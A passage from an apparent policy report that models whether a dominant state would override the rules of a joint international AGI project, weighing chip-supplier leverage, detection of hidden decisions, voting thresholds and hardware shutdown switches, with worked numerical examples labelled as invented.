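Suppose the payoffs inside the project are the same as in the worked example, and the weak member would get 4 a year if nobody had founded the project, 1 a year outside it in good standing, and −11 a year without AI-related trade. These values are invented.

| The member's alternative | Yearly value | Most overrides it will accept | Lowest override cost (K) that keeps it in |
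|---|---|---|---|
| No project exists | 4 | 20% of years | 32 |
| Outside, in good standing | 1 | 30% of years | 28 |
| Outside, without AI-related trade | −11 | 70% of years | 12 |

Exclusion can therefore sustain a project that would otherwise collapse. If the dominant state could get 6 a year alone and the weak member's alternative was worth 4, no K would satisfy both sides. If exclusion reduced that alternative to 1, the weak member would join. But even at the highest K the dominant state would accept, about 31, the weak member would average only 3.3 a year, less than the 4 it would get if the project had never existed. Gruber describes this situation.

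Forethought would give outsiders benefits to discourage them from stealing models or racing to build their own. The same benefits would protect members, because any member could become an outsider. If countries in good standing got reliable access to AI, a member would lose less by leaving, so the dominant state would have to treat it better. But this protection depends on the promise of access being kept. The members would vote on who is in good standing, and the United States would have enough votes to block a decision.

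The project would also rely on some members to enforce the exclusion. To keep chips from outsiders, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to control what their own companies sell. Unlike New Zealand, any of these countries could weaken the penalty for leaving if it left.

### Do the suppliers have the upper hand?

On the pessimistic view, the allies have little bargaining power. Forethought warns that if the United States would otherwise build AGI alone, countries that stay out risk total disempowerment. They would then accept almost any terms to join.

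But Forethought also lists threats they could make. The chip suppliers could refuse to sell to the United States, or offer to supply China. Others could close their markets to American AI, forbid their citizens to work on it, or start an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European aircraft maker that ended American dominance of the airliner market. Forethought even includes cyberattacks and war. It admits that much of this looks unlikely now, but argues that governments would behave differently if they thought AGI was close. The Bennett School (2026) also argues that a place in the AI supply chain can give a country far more leverage than its diplomatic weight suggests.

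A dispute between the United States and the Netherlands gives some idea of how useful such leverage is. From 2022 to 2024 the United States pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML, a Dutch company, from selling China certain lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. ASML is also the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which the most advanced chips require, so the Dutch should have been in an unusually strong position. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan, a former policy lead at Britain's AI Security Institute, interviewed senior former officials from both governments about the dispute.

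The Dutch got a delay of several months between the deal and the start of their controls, and ASML shipped a reported 37 of the machines to China in October and November 2023 alone. The Dutch government cancelled the remaining licences soon after the United States found out. The interviews supported the view that the Dutch wouldn't have acted when they did without American pressure.

Throughout the dispute, the United States could have used a rule that extends its export controls to foreign goods made with American technology. The main reason it held back was the Biden administration's commitment to its alliances. One official also mentioned the hard-to-measure benefits of keeping cooperation voluntary, and there was some concern that allies would design American parts out of their products. No former American official gave fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason.

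Like the NASA warnings about Intelsat, this is direct evidence for the mechanism in Stone's theory. But the officials mainly valued cooperation across the whole alliance, and the Dutch monopoly added little. Several of the officials now think they should have pushed harder, and an administration that cared less about alliances presumably would have.

ASML couldn't easily cut off the United States in any case. A subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source for its EUV machines, and ASML builds the machines under an American licence. Dylan concludes that a supplier has real leverage only if the stronger country can't replace its product, would suffer more than the supplier from a cutoff, and can't make the supplier back down by retaliating, even in other fields such as finance or defence.

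The dispute was about sales to China, so the Dutch never had to decide whether to withhold machines from the United States. They might be more willing to do so if they expected to lose their independence otherwise. But the United States would then also be more willing to retaliate, so higher stakes might not strengthen the supplier's position.

### What lasts once the chips arrive

| What the project needs | How much depends on allies | What leverage remains once the chips are running |
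|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML makes every EUV machine, about 70 a year | None over those chips, some over later ones |
| Memory | South Korean firms made about four-fifths of high-bandwidth memory in 2025 | None over those chips, but new ones need more |
| Materials | Japanese firms make most photoresist, the light-sensitive coating for silicon wafers | The same, and factories use it up constantly |
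| Money | The eight allies would pay about a sixth | None over money already spent |
| Researchers | Many leading researchers are foreign | Falls as AI does more of the research |
| Sites | Half the computers would be on allied soil | Grows as chips arrive |

These suppliers' leverage comes from their control of future chips. If the number of chips the project needed tripled each year, two-thirds of the next year's chips would still have to come from the factories, and the suppliers would keep most of their influence. If it grew by only a fifth, they could withhold just a sixth of the total. Forethought's report on Intelsat acknowledges that the United States could stop depending on ASML and on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, once it owns enough chips to develop AGI.

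The suppliers' threats would also take effect at different speeds. If ASML stopped delivering machines, factories could keep using the ones they have, and the shortage would develop slowly. Withdrawing ASML's engineers would do damage sooner, because they work on site and some repairs depend on their experience. Halting supplies of memory or photoresist would affect the chip factories faster still, since both are used in every production run.

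Money gives the allies much less leverage. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if present trends continue. If the shares for countries in good standing are free, the eight allies would have to pay about $167 billion of that. Brookings reports that the American companies Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle are expected to spend over $700 billion in total on capital projects in 2026. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of the allies' whole contribution in about three months.

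Foreign talent may give members less leverage than it first appears to. The Paris Peace Forum counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes Canadians and Europeans who already work in American laboratories, and their governments would struggle to call them home. AI agents also now do much of the work in these laboratories, so losing a researcher may matter less each year.

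A government that hosts a data centre can still cut the power after the chips have arrived. But the United States would depend on foreign sites only if the treaty required it to, since electricity is generally cheaper in the United States than in the other likely founding countries. Forethought proposes putting half the computers abroad, partly to make it harder for the United States to seize the project, and adding shutdown switches for the same purpose.

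### Buying access instead

A country that didn't join could buy access to AI from American companies, but the US government can cut that access off. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company responded by disabling both models for everyone (Fortune, 2026). Access to Fable 5 returned about two weeks later, after talks in which the government sought to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

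The policy analyst Anton Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that the effect on allies was an accident. In his account, the administration was worried about cybersecurity at home, used export controls because they were the quickest tool available, and hardly considered foreign users. This is more worrying for the customers than deliberate pressure would be, because the administration had made no demand that they could meet to get the models back.

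Buying chips has similar risks. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the United States. The official reason was that the chips might end up in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Singapore was included although it had signed Pax Silica, an American-led arrangement, less than a year earlier, so joining such an arrangement evidently doesn't guarantee access to American chips.

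Customers could bargain for better terms, and Leicht has elsewhere argued for importing frontier AI under an agreed framework. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, describes a proposal for countries to pool what they control, such as Dutch lithography, Korean memory, Japanese equipment, and Canadian and Norwegian energy, and use it to bargain for access to American models. Nobody has tried this. Pooling would address one of the weaknesses in the Dutch case, because the United States would find it harder to punish several suppliers at once, but the suppliers would have to trust one another not to accept a separate deal.

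### Models that nobody can switch off

A country can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of them are mostly Chinese, and in mid-2026 they were about four months behind the best closed models. No government can take back a downloaded copy, so as long as a country has the chips to run these models, its outside option can't easily get worse than them.

A four-month lag matters more when progress is faster. If what AI can produce doubles every year, a country four months behind has about 79 percent of what the leader has. If it doubles every month, the country has about 6 percent.

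The lag may also grow. Developers of open-weight models learn by observing the best closed models and training on their answers. Leicht argues that this will stop working if the United States keeps its best models out of public view. A successful AGI project would probably do that, and its members would also have agreed not to train large open-weight models. Open-weight models would therefore be a worse alternative for a member thinking of leaving a few years into the project than they are today.

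### Could middle powers build their own?

Leicht estimates that a group of allied democracies could build a frontier model for about $500 billion over four years. More than half would be spent on about 3 million advanced Nvidia chips and the data centres for them. Salaries and hiring researchers away from American companies would cost about $65 billion, and maintaining public support, for example through cheaper electricity, would cost another $80 billion. If all went well, the group might have a frontier model within about two years.

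EFAI's initial funding is well under 1 percent of that sum. The Paris Peace Forum is more optimistic about cost. It points to more than €20 billion of planned European computing capacity, and in July 2026 the EU invited bids for seven large AI computing centres (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). The Forum also cites DeepSeek and Mistral as developers that came near the frontier cheaply. Leicht objects that the low figures quoted for Chinese models cover only the final training run and leave out the cost of earlier experiments and of the AI agents that help with the research.

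American opposition is the harder problem, because the group would need American chips and the United States could refuse to sell them. Leicht proposes that the group threaten to withhold lithography machines and materials in return, which would also give Nvidia a reason to lobby Washington on the group's behalf. The Dutch case is a reason to be cautious about this plan, although here the group would only be asking to keep buying chips. The United States could also tempt members away one at a time with data centres and exemptions from export controls. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, and all three are on Forethought's list of founders.

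Leicht doesn't expect any of this to happen, because finance ministries won't risk $500 billion on a speculative project. Others think it would be the wrong aim anyway. Brookings recommends that middle powers concentrate on critical and regulated uses, where control matters more than cost. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues that a model near the frontier is good enough for most purposes, from manufacturing to healthcare. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) suggests that countries share infrastructure under a looser arrangement than a treaty organisation, as the coalition behind the public AI model Apertus did.

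The disagreement is about how much having the best models matters. If slightly older models are good enough, middle powers can manage without membership, and the dominant state has to treat members well to keep them. If middle powers need the best models, the only alternative that would make them fully independent is a shared project of their own, which is also the only alternative that would end their good standing under Forethought's treaty.

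### Turning to China

Few of the proposed founders could credibly turn to China. Most depend on the United States for their defence, and they would be exchanging one dominant partner for one they trust less. China would also have trouble replacing everything they lost, since the United States and its allies control the most advanced chip production.

A partial move towards China is more plausible. A government could use Chinese open-weight models without any alliance, and the chip suppliers could sell more to China, which accounted for 29 percent of ASML's sales in 2023. Suppliers may gain more from threatening to do this than from doing it, because a supplier that carried out the threat would lose its influence over the United States and its place in the project. Countries such as Brazil and Indonesia, which now need American licences for chips and were never on the list of founders, have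 less to lose by moving towards China.

### Why would the United States join?

The United States could probably build AGI without a treaty, so Forethought has to explain why it would give other countries votes. One of the first reasons Forethought lists is sharing the cost, but partners who share the cost also share the profits. Suppose the project costs $1 trillion and is worth $10 trillion. The United States would gain $9 trillion by building it alone. With 52 percent of the shares, it would receive $5.2 trillion and pay about $0.6 trillion, for a gain of $4.6 trillion. The joint project would have to be worth about $18 trillion for the United States to gain as much as it would alone. If sharing didn't change the project's value, the United States would be better off sharing only if the project lost money.

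Sharing costs could still matter if investors or Congress wouldn't provide the full amount, as Congress wouldn't for Mexico's bailout in 1995. But a government that expected AGI to be worth many times its cost would presumably find the money.

Secure supplies give the United States a better reason to share control. The project could guarantee it the first claim on advanced chips, get ASML and TSMC to expand production, and stop sales to countries not in good standing. But the United States already gets some of this without giving anyone a vote. Pax Silica coordinates suppliers, and American export rules cover equipment made in Dutch factories. The allies would have to withhold something they now provide before they could exchange it for a share of control.

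An international project might also attract people who would refuse to work on a national one. Forethought thinks this applies to leading American researchers as well as foreigners, especially since they would have to accept strict security. Rivals would also have less reason to sabotage or attack a project that promised them some of the benefits, so the United States might get a longer lead and more time to deal with dangers. These gains are harder to get in other ways, but they appeal most to a government that already worries about what AGI could do.

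Forethought therefore distinguishes two situations. If American leaders expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did, they will care more about sharing the cost. If they expect AI to start improving itself very rapidly, they will pay far more to control it, and other countries will be more willing to carry out extreme threats. Forethought thinks a joint project is more likely in the second situation but expects something close to the first. The United States shared Intelsat largely for the propaganda value, and there is no sign yet that it expects a similar benefit from sharing control of AI.

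The United States would also need a reason to stay. If it left, it could make the decisions its partners had vetoed and keep their share of the profits, but it would lose the computers in allied countries and perhaps its suppliers' cooperation. It would also lose the other members' promise not to train rival models. That promise could be worth more to it than their money, unless it could stop them from training such models by withholding chips. In November 2026 it was already deciding which countries could buy those chips.

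## Would an override of an AGI project be seen and answered in time?

A dominant state refrains from overriding an organisation's rules because it expects to need its partners later. It must also expect them to discover an override and respond while they can still do it serious harm. If the project built AGI, the state might no longer need its partners, and AI could progress too quickly for them to discover an override and respond in time.

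### A promise that loses its value

Suppose the United States promises its partners a lasting share of control over AGI. Until AGI exists, the United States has good reasons to keep that promise, because it wants the partners' chips, money and data centres. Afterwards it may have few reasons to keep it. The partners can see this in advance, so the promise may be worth little to them even if the leaders who make it are sincere.

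In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when a deal would leave both better off. One of his answers is that a state growing stronger can't commit itself to restraint later. In 1914, for example, German and Austrian leaders feared Russia's growing power. Russia might have liked to promise not to press them too hard in the Balkans, but Fearon argues that such a promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. A stronger Russia would have been tempted to act more aggressively because Austria would have had to accept it.

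This argument holds even if neither state is greedy or misinformed. The weakening state understands its rival but fears the peace it will have to accept later. Fearon claims that this fear made Germany much more willing to risk war, not that it caused the First World War by itself.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for when such bargains break down:

δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

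M₁ is what the rising state can secure for itself by breaking with the other, and M₂ is what the declining state can secure the same way. B is everything there is to divide, t is the present period, and δ is how much a state values the next period compared with this one. The left side measures how much the rising state's position improves by the next period, and the right side measures what the two states gain by cooperating. The bargain fails if the left side is larger.

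In an invented example without discounting (δ = 1), an AGI project is worth 110 in total, 10 before AGI and 100 afterwards. If it broke up today, the dominant state could secure 50 and its partners 30, so cooperation is worth an extra 30. Once AGI exists, the dominant state could secure 95 of the remaining 100 alone. Its position improves by 45, which is more than the 30 gained from cooperation, so the bargain fails. The partners can count on at most 15 (10 now and 5 later), so they would do better to break away immediately and take 30. Yet both sides would have preferred a split of 70 for the dominant state and 40 for its partners to a break-up.

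If the dominant state could secure only 75 after AGI, its position would improve by 25 and the bargain would hold. It would also hold if the partners could secure only 10 by breaking away, because 15 is better than 10. But in the second case the partners stay because they are weak, and the dominant state can give them very little.

Powell's condition therefore implies that partners with leverage should use it early, by withholding supplies or refusing to join. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops it. Between allies, a refusal to supply chips is much more likely than an attack.

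The timing of renegotiation makes this worse. Under Forethought's draft treaty, the founders would agree permanent terms within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. The partners in an AGI project might be at their weakest by then, whereas Intelsat's members expected to be stronger by the time of their talks.

Fearon writes that a rising state can avoid this problem by limiting its own future strength, so that others have less reason to act against it now. In the old European balance of power, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. The United States could do something similar by putting computers under its partners' control, but it would have a reason to do so only if those partners could hurt it by refusing to cooperate.

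### When V falls from 60 to 10

The worked example shows what happens if the partners stay. The value of their future cooperation to the dominant state, V, was 60, which gave an override cost K of 32 and an override in one year out of five. If V falls to 10, then

K = 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7

and the yearly chance of an override is (40 − 7)/40, or about 0.83. The weak member then averages −14.75 a year. That is worse than the −11 it would get outside the project without any AI-related trade, although losing that trade would presumably cost far more once AGI existed.

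V, the present value of future cooperation, can fall from 60 to 10 before AGI arrives. At an interest rate of 5 percent, cooperation worth 3 a year is worth 60 today if it continues forever, but only 10 if the dominant state expects to need it for a little under four more years. So a government confident that it would have AGI in four years and not need partners afterwards would already have lost most of its reason to hold back from an override.

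In many repeated dealings, the threat of future punishment deters cheating. Fearon points out that this threat fails when one betrayal can eliminate the victim for good, as between two gunslingers who could each shoot the other in the back. It might also fail to deter an override that gave one state lasting control of superintelligence, because the state's partners would have no later chance to retaliate.

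The government's interests may also differ from the country's. Powell shows that if fighting and winning would help a ruling faction stay in power, it may reject a settlement that would benefit its state as a whole. By the same logic, leaders who thought controlling AGI would keep them in office might override the project's rules even if the United States still needed its allies.

But most of the original 60 had to come from cooperation outside the organisation, such as in alliances. V would fall to 10 only if AGI also made that cooperation much less valuable, and no longer needing foreign chips would not be enough to do that.

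### What could the partners see?

Construction is the easiest thing to observe. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes how analysts recognise a data centre by its large pale roof, cooling equipment and electrical substations. In April 2025 the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. Satellite images showed that the foundations were unfinished that month and that the steelwork was only nearing completion around August. At an xAI site in Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines, although the company had sought permits for 15.

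Satellite images reveal much less once a building is finished. They don't show the chips, and parked cars show only that staff are probably there. Estimates of the Memphis site's power ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300. Electricity records help, but *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that a steady load of 10 megawatts could also come from a paper mill or a large hospital.

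Large training runs are also hard to hide, because they need so many chips and so much power. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls them reasonably visible industrial events and notes that they can leave evidence before a model is finished. But some reasoning models become more capable when given more computing time to answer a question, which needs no new training run.

It is much harder to tell what a known data centre is doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking the uses a state declares and checking that it has no others. The paper concentrates on work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months. Most of its methods may not catch a frontier model running on a small number of chips, and looking at public products wouldn't reveal secret models.

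A model used only inside the organisation that built it leaves outsiders almost no evidence. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that users, researchers and journalists notice what a public model does, while outsiders learn about an internal one only what the company tells them. Companies sometimes use internal versions that comply with any request, and staff with the right permissions can change an internal model's standing instructions. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) had to speculate about how companies govern their internal systems because outsiders know so little about them.

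Tampering with an AI model is easier to notice when the model has public users. In May 2025, somebody at xAI made an unauthorised change to the instructions of Grok, the company's chatbot, and it began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. People noticed within hours because the change was crude and Grok was answering them in public. They would have had little chance of noticing a subtle change to a model that only one government used.

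| Decision | What partners could observe | Ease of hiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Building a large data centre | Buildings, cooling equipment, power lines | Very hard |
| Training a very large model | Chip orders, months of heavy power use | Hard |
| Releasing a model | The model itself | Impossible |
| Using a model internally before release | Little without someone inside | Easy |
| Giving one country's agencies priority access | Little, since the same chips are busy either way | Easy |
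| Changing a model's instructions | Perhaps odd behaviour, if they can use the same model | Easy |

Partners in a joint project would be better placed than outsiders to notice an override, because they would have seats on its board, their own staff in it and some of its computers on their soil. But board members don't see everything. The IMF's directors, for example, take no part in the missions that negotiate its loans. If an American company developed the models under contract, as Forethought proposes, most of the decisions that are easy to hide would be made inside that company.

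Even invited inspectors can't always publish their evidence or tell what it shows. The research organisation METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR had seen that evidence and could still publish its main conclusions. But much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full access wouldn't always have settled what was going on.

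Partners could ask for more access, but inspections also reveal secrets. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. A dominant state could likewise refuse inspections of its AI work to protect its secrets, and its partners might find it hard to tell a real security concern from an excuse.

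An insider might also reveal an override. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but the programmes' value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. An override that needs thousands of people is likely to leak, but only a few people may need to know about a change to a model's instructions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars on evading the checks.

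Better visibility would do little to prevent overrides if the partners' cooperation were no longer worth much. Raising s, the chance that they notice an override, from 0.1 to 1 cuts the share of years with an override from 88 to 20 percent when V is 60, but only from 94 to 83 percent when V is 10.

### How much time would the partners have?

METR measures AI progress partly by time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours. The table applies that doubling rate to the time past responses took.

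| Past response | Time it took | Doublings at the current rate |
|---|---|---|
| WTO members' replacement for the appeals court | Under 5 months from the collapse | About 1 |
| The International Criminal Court's change of software | About 19 months | About 5 |
| The Chiang Mai Initiative | About two and a half years | About 8 |
| Britain's atomic bomb | About 6 years | About 20 |
| First flight of the Ariane rocket | 11 years | About 37 |

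According to FAS, a data centre alone usually takes 18 to 30 months to go from concept to operation, which is enough time for five to eight doublings. Five doublings would take time horizons from 27 hours to almost 900, or more than five months of full-time work. The larger numbers aren't forecasts, because nobody can confidently extend such a steep trend for a decade. But they show that if a partner began building a substitute only after an override, the technology would change many times over before the substitute was ready.

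AI progress may also be speeding up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to the research probably caused most of the increase. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors without human help, less than a year away.

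The result of the worked example depends partly on how long the dominant state expects to need its partners and how long they take to respond. Cooperation counts towards K only if the partners withdraw it while the dominant state still needs it. The table keeps the other starting values and shows the yearly chance of an override.

| Dominant state needs its partners for | They respond at once | They respond after 2 years | They respond after 5 years |
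|---|---|---|---|
| Ever | 20% | 27% | 36% |
| 10 more years | 66% | 73% | 82% |
| 5 more years | 79% | 86% | 95% |
| 2 more years | 88% | 95% | 95% |

How long the dominant state needs its partners matters more than how quickly they respond to an override. If it needs them indefinitely, it overrides the rules in only about one year in three, even if they take five years to respond. If it needs them for only five more years, it overrides the rules in about four years in five, even if they respond immediately.

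Partners could cut the power to a data centre on their own soil within hours, publicise an override within days, or stop shipments within weeks. But these responses work only if the partners find out in time. Daley warns that discovering a forbidden training run after somebody has copied the finished model provides "information, not a warning". Switching off a data centre in Canada, for example, wouldn't remove a copy that the United States already had at home.

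### What if progress is gradual?

All this assumes that AGI arrives quickly and makes the partners dispensable, which may be wrong. Models are still weaker at tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Research depends partly on choosing what to work on, so it may speed up less than software tasks.

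Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates when AI will automate AI research from whether progress will then accelerate to superintelligence. The METR study persuaded him that automation is much closer, but changed his view on acceleration only moderately. AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without running short of computing power for experiments. This rules out the most pessimistic views about such a bottleneck, though Davidson thinks one could still appear later.

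Slower progress would make bargains easier to keep. Powell describes a later result of Fearon's on states bargaining over sources of power, such as territory. If each small concession shifts power only slightly, the states never fight. The stronger state keeps asking for a little more, each time as much as the other will accept without fighting. Powell adds that a sudden jump in power can break this pattern, though the jump must be fairly large in the version where war destroys part of what the states are fighting over.

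This result is less comforting for the partners than for the project. The partners avoid a sudden break, but the stronger state takes the gains from avoiding it, and the partners give up a little more control each time. A project could survive for many years this way while its weaker members' votes mattered less and less.

Short leads would help them more. If rival models are only a few months behind, the United States can't gain lasting control through one override and still needs allies against China. Daley thinks states are most likely to accept monitoring when none of them can be sure of turning a temporary lead into a durable one. A leader that expected a durable lead would have little reason to let others watch it. But when progress is very fast, even a few months can be a large lead.

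AGI would also depend on mines, ports and factories, and be subject to foreign laws. It could design a better battery long before anyone had built the factories to make it, and it couldn't force a foreign government to let it sell anything. Microsoft earns about half its revenue outside the United States. American intelligence satellites send their data to ground stations abroad, including Pine Gap in central Australia. Control of AGI wouldn't quickly replace these factories, markets and ground stations, and allied chip suppliers would keep their leverage for as long as the project needed new chips.

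Partners can sometimes retaliate quickly in these other fields. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced new tariffs, China restricted exports of seven rare earth metals. A shortage of magnets containing these metals closed a Ford factory in Chicago for a week in May, and in June American negotiators were in London trying to restore the exports. No American ally has as much control over a material the United States needs as urgently, and most would put their own defence at risk by retaliating. But several acting together could still do serious damage.

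These are good reasons to doubt that V would fall to 10 as soon as a project succeeded. They give less reason to expect the dominant state to hold back, because its decision depends on what its leaders believe. Suppose they think they are equally likely to need their partners for only five more years or forever. V is then about 36 and K about 20, so they override the rules in about half of all years. The leaders might later find they were wrong about AGI and regret the overrides, but their partners would already have suffered them.

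### Tight, loose and absent limits

The worked example gives a rough idea of how much depends on each assumption.

| Limits | Assumptions | Override cost (K) | Years with an override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | The dominant state always needs its partners, and they notice every override and respond at once | 32 | 20% |
| Loose | It always needs them, but they notice 70 percent of overrides and take two years to respond | 21 | 47% |
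| Looser | It needs them for ten more years, and they notice everything and respond at once | 14 | 66% |
| Absent | It needs them for two more years, and they take two years to respond | 2 | 95% |

The gradual-progress view supports the rows with a lasting need, but gradual progress alone wouldn't make the limits tight, because it wouldn't reveal hidden decisions. Very fast progress could remove every limit except the direct cost of 2, even in a completely transparent project.

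A member would stay in the project only under tight limits if it could leave in good standing, but would stay even under the looser ones if leaving meant losing all AI-related trade.

The limits on overrides could also be tight for some decisions in a project and loose for others. The United States might follow the rules when members voted on where to build data centres or when to release a model, because a breach would be obvious. It would have much less reason to follow them when deciding which agencies used the newest model first, or what instructions that model had. Under Forethought's plan, two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to any change to the models' basic goals and any decision to deploy them. Partners can enforce that rule only if they know which version of a model is running and who is using it.

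## Which rules and technical safeguards would tighten the limits on an AGI project?

A safeguard helps the weaker members of an AGI project if it makes overrides more costly for the dominant state or less harmful to everyone else. But a safeguard can be too strong, because the dominant state must still be willing to join. In the worked example, it refuses once the override cost, K, rises above about 34.

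### Who could pass a major decision?

Under Forethought's plan, the United States would hold 52 percent of the project's equity, the other eight founders would share 15 percent, and countries in good standing would share 10 percent. The project would sell the remaining 23 percent in stages. Votes would be proportional to equity, but companies that buy equity couldn't vote.

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds. They include which company develops the models, what limits apply to the models' goals, when to deploy a model, and any amendment to the treaty.

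Whether the United States could make these alone too depends on whether equity without a vote counts towards the total. Forethought doesn't specify this, even in the plan's footnotes. It is also unclear whether countries in good standing that aren't members could vote with their 10 percent, since the draft treaty lists influence over decisions only as a benefit of membership.

| Who buys the 23 percent | Does the reserved 10 percent vote? | What counts towards the total | US share | What the US needs to reach two-thirds |
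|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | All equity | 52% | 14.7 points from other countries' 48 |
| Companies | Yes | All equity | 52% | 14.7 points from other countries' 25 |
| Companies | Yes | Only equity with a vote | 67.5% (52 of 77) | Nothing |
| Companies | No | All equity | 52% | 14.7 of the other founders' 15 points |
| Companies | No | Only equity with a vote | 77.6% (52 of 67) | Nothing |

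The same treaty could therefore let the United States decide everything or give a veto to any partner with more than a third of a percentage point.

The United States might start with two-thirds of the votes. If unsold equity doesn't count, only 77 points would count at first, and the United States' 52 would be 67.5 percent of them. Its share would fall below two-thirds once other countries had bought more than one point. But excluding a would-be member is a major decision, so the United States could keep out any country whose purchase threatened its control.

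The main text of the plan also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to any major decision. The United States would then need the support of five of its eight partners, and any four could block a decision, however small their shares. An abstention wouldn't count as agreement, whereas at the IMF it usually lets a decision through.

The draft treaty omits this test, probably by oversight, since one of Forethought's aims is that no single country should control superintelligence. But if governments signed the treaty as drafted, and only voting equity counted, the United States could amend it alone. It could lawfully abolish every other safeguard, or decide that a country that had left was no longer in good standing.

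Under the founders' test, the United States would have to break a rule to do these things, so its partners would have a clear breach to object to, even though the test couldn't physically stop it. The partners' votes would also have more influence in ordinary years. Adding this test to the treaty matters more than settling how to count equity, because the United States would need five partners' votes however large its share was. The United States might well agree, since it would keep its majority on routine matters and it accepted a similar need for allied votes at Intelsat.

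### Computers on allied soil

Forethought proposes placing half of the project's computers in partner countries, which could switch them off if the United States took over the project. This would set the United States back by about as long as the project's computing power takes to double, whether that is six months or a year. American companies' own data centres might make up some of the loss sooner.

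Dividing the computers also slows the project if the other countries build more slowly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) ranks the United States and the United Arab Emirates as the most competitive locations, largely because major projects move fastest there. It estimates that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre over $500 million, or more than 5 percent of its lifetime value. If the foreign half of the project opened a year late, the project would lose only about 2.5 percent of its lifetime value by this measure. The United States might accept that loss, unless a rival was so close behind that a year mattered more than the money.

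### Shutdown switches

Forethought would also give the leaders of every founding country access to switches that shut down the data centres. It concedes in a footnote that the United States might not accept this, and suggests that each founder could instead own a fixed share of the chips and be able to destroy that share if it thought others were breaking the agreement.

The simplest off-switch cuts the power to the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* judges a complete shutdown reliable when all the chips are in monitored buildings, but it doesn't assess legal or sovereignty problems, which matter most here. For example, a Japanese official at a site in Texas could cut the power only if American guards let them.

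An off-switch that worked against the host government would probably have to be built into the chips. In one design, a chip stops working unless it regularly receives a new cryptographic licence, so partners could disable it by refusing to sign one. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the readiness of 20 such mechanisms. Off-switches in chips still need research and development. Control shared among several governments is speculative and has no prototype. Remote disablement is also politically speculative because many states would refuse to give anyone else that power.

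Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a related arrangement in which a large training run can begin only after several parties have signed. Ansari cites an estimate that chip features like these would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into widespread use, or five and a half to eight years in all. The project might have built AGI by then.

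The number of founders who can use the switch also matters. Suppose any one of the nine can use it alone, and each has a 2 percent chance a year of doing so by mistake, under pressure from a rival, or to extract concessions. The project would then have about a one in six chance of a shutdown each year.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses chips that follow rules set by a group of governments. All the governments would have to sign any new rules, and the rules would expire after, for example, three months. If renewal also needed every signature, any government could threaten to stop all the chips by refusing to sign. A government that had secretly removed the controls from its own chips could refuse and disable only everyone else's. One remedy is to let a majority renew the existing rules. In an AGI project with nine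 founders, five would then have to refuse before any chips stopped.

The partners would also have to trust the chips, which an American company would probably design. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample. If 1,000 chips had been altered and inspectors tested one chip in every 1,000, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip. But stealing a model might take only one altered chip, and the inspectors would have a 0.1 percent chance of finding it.

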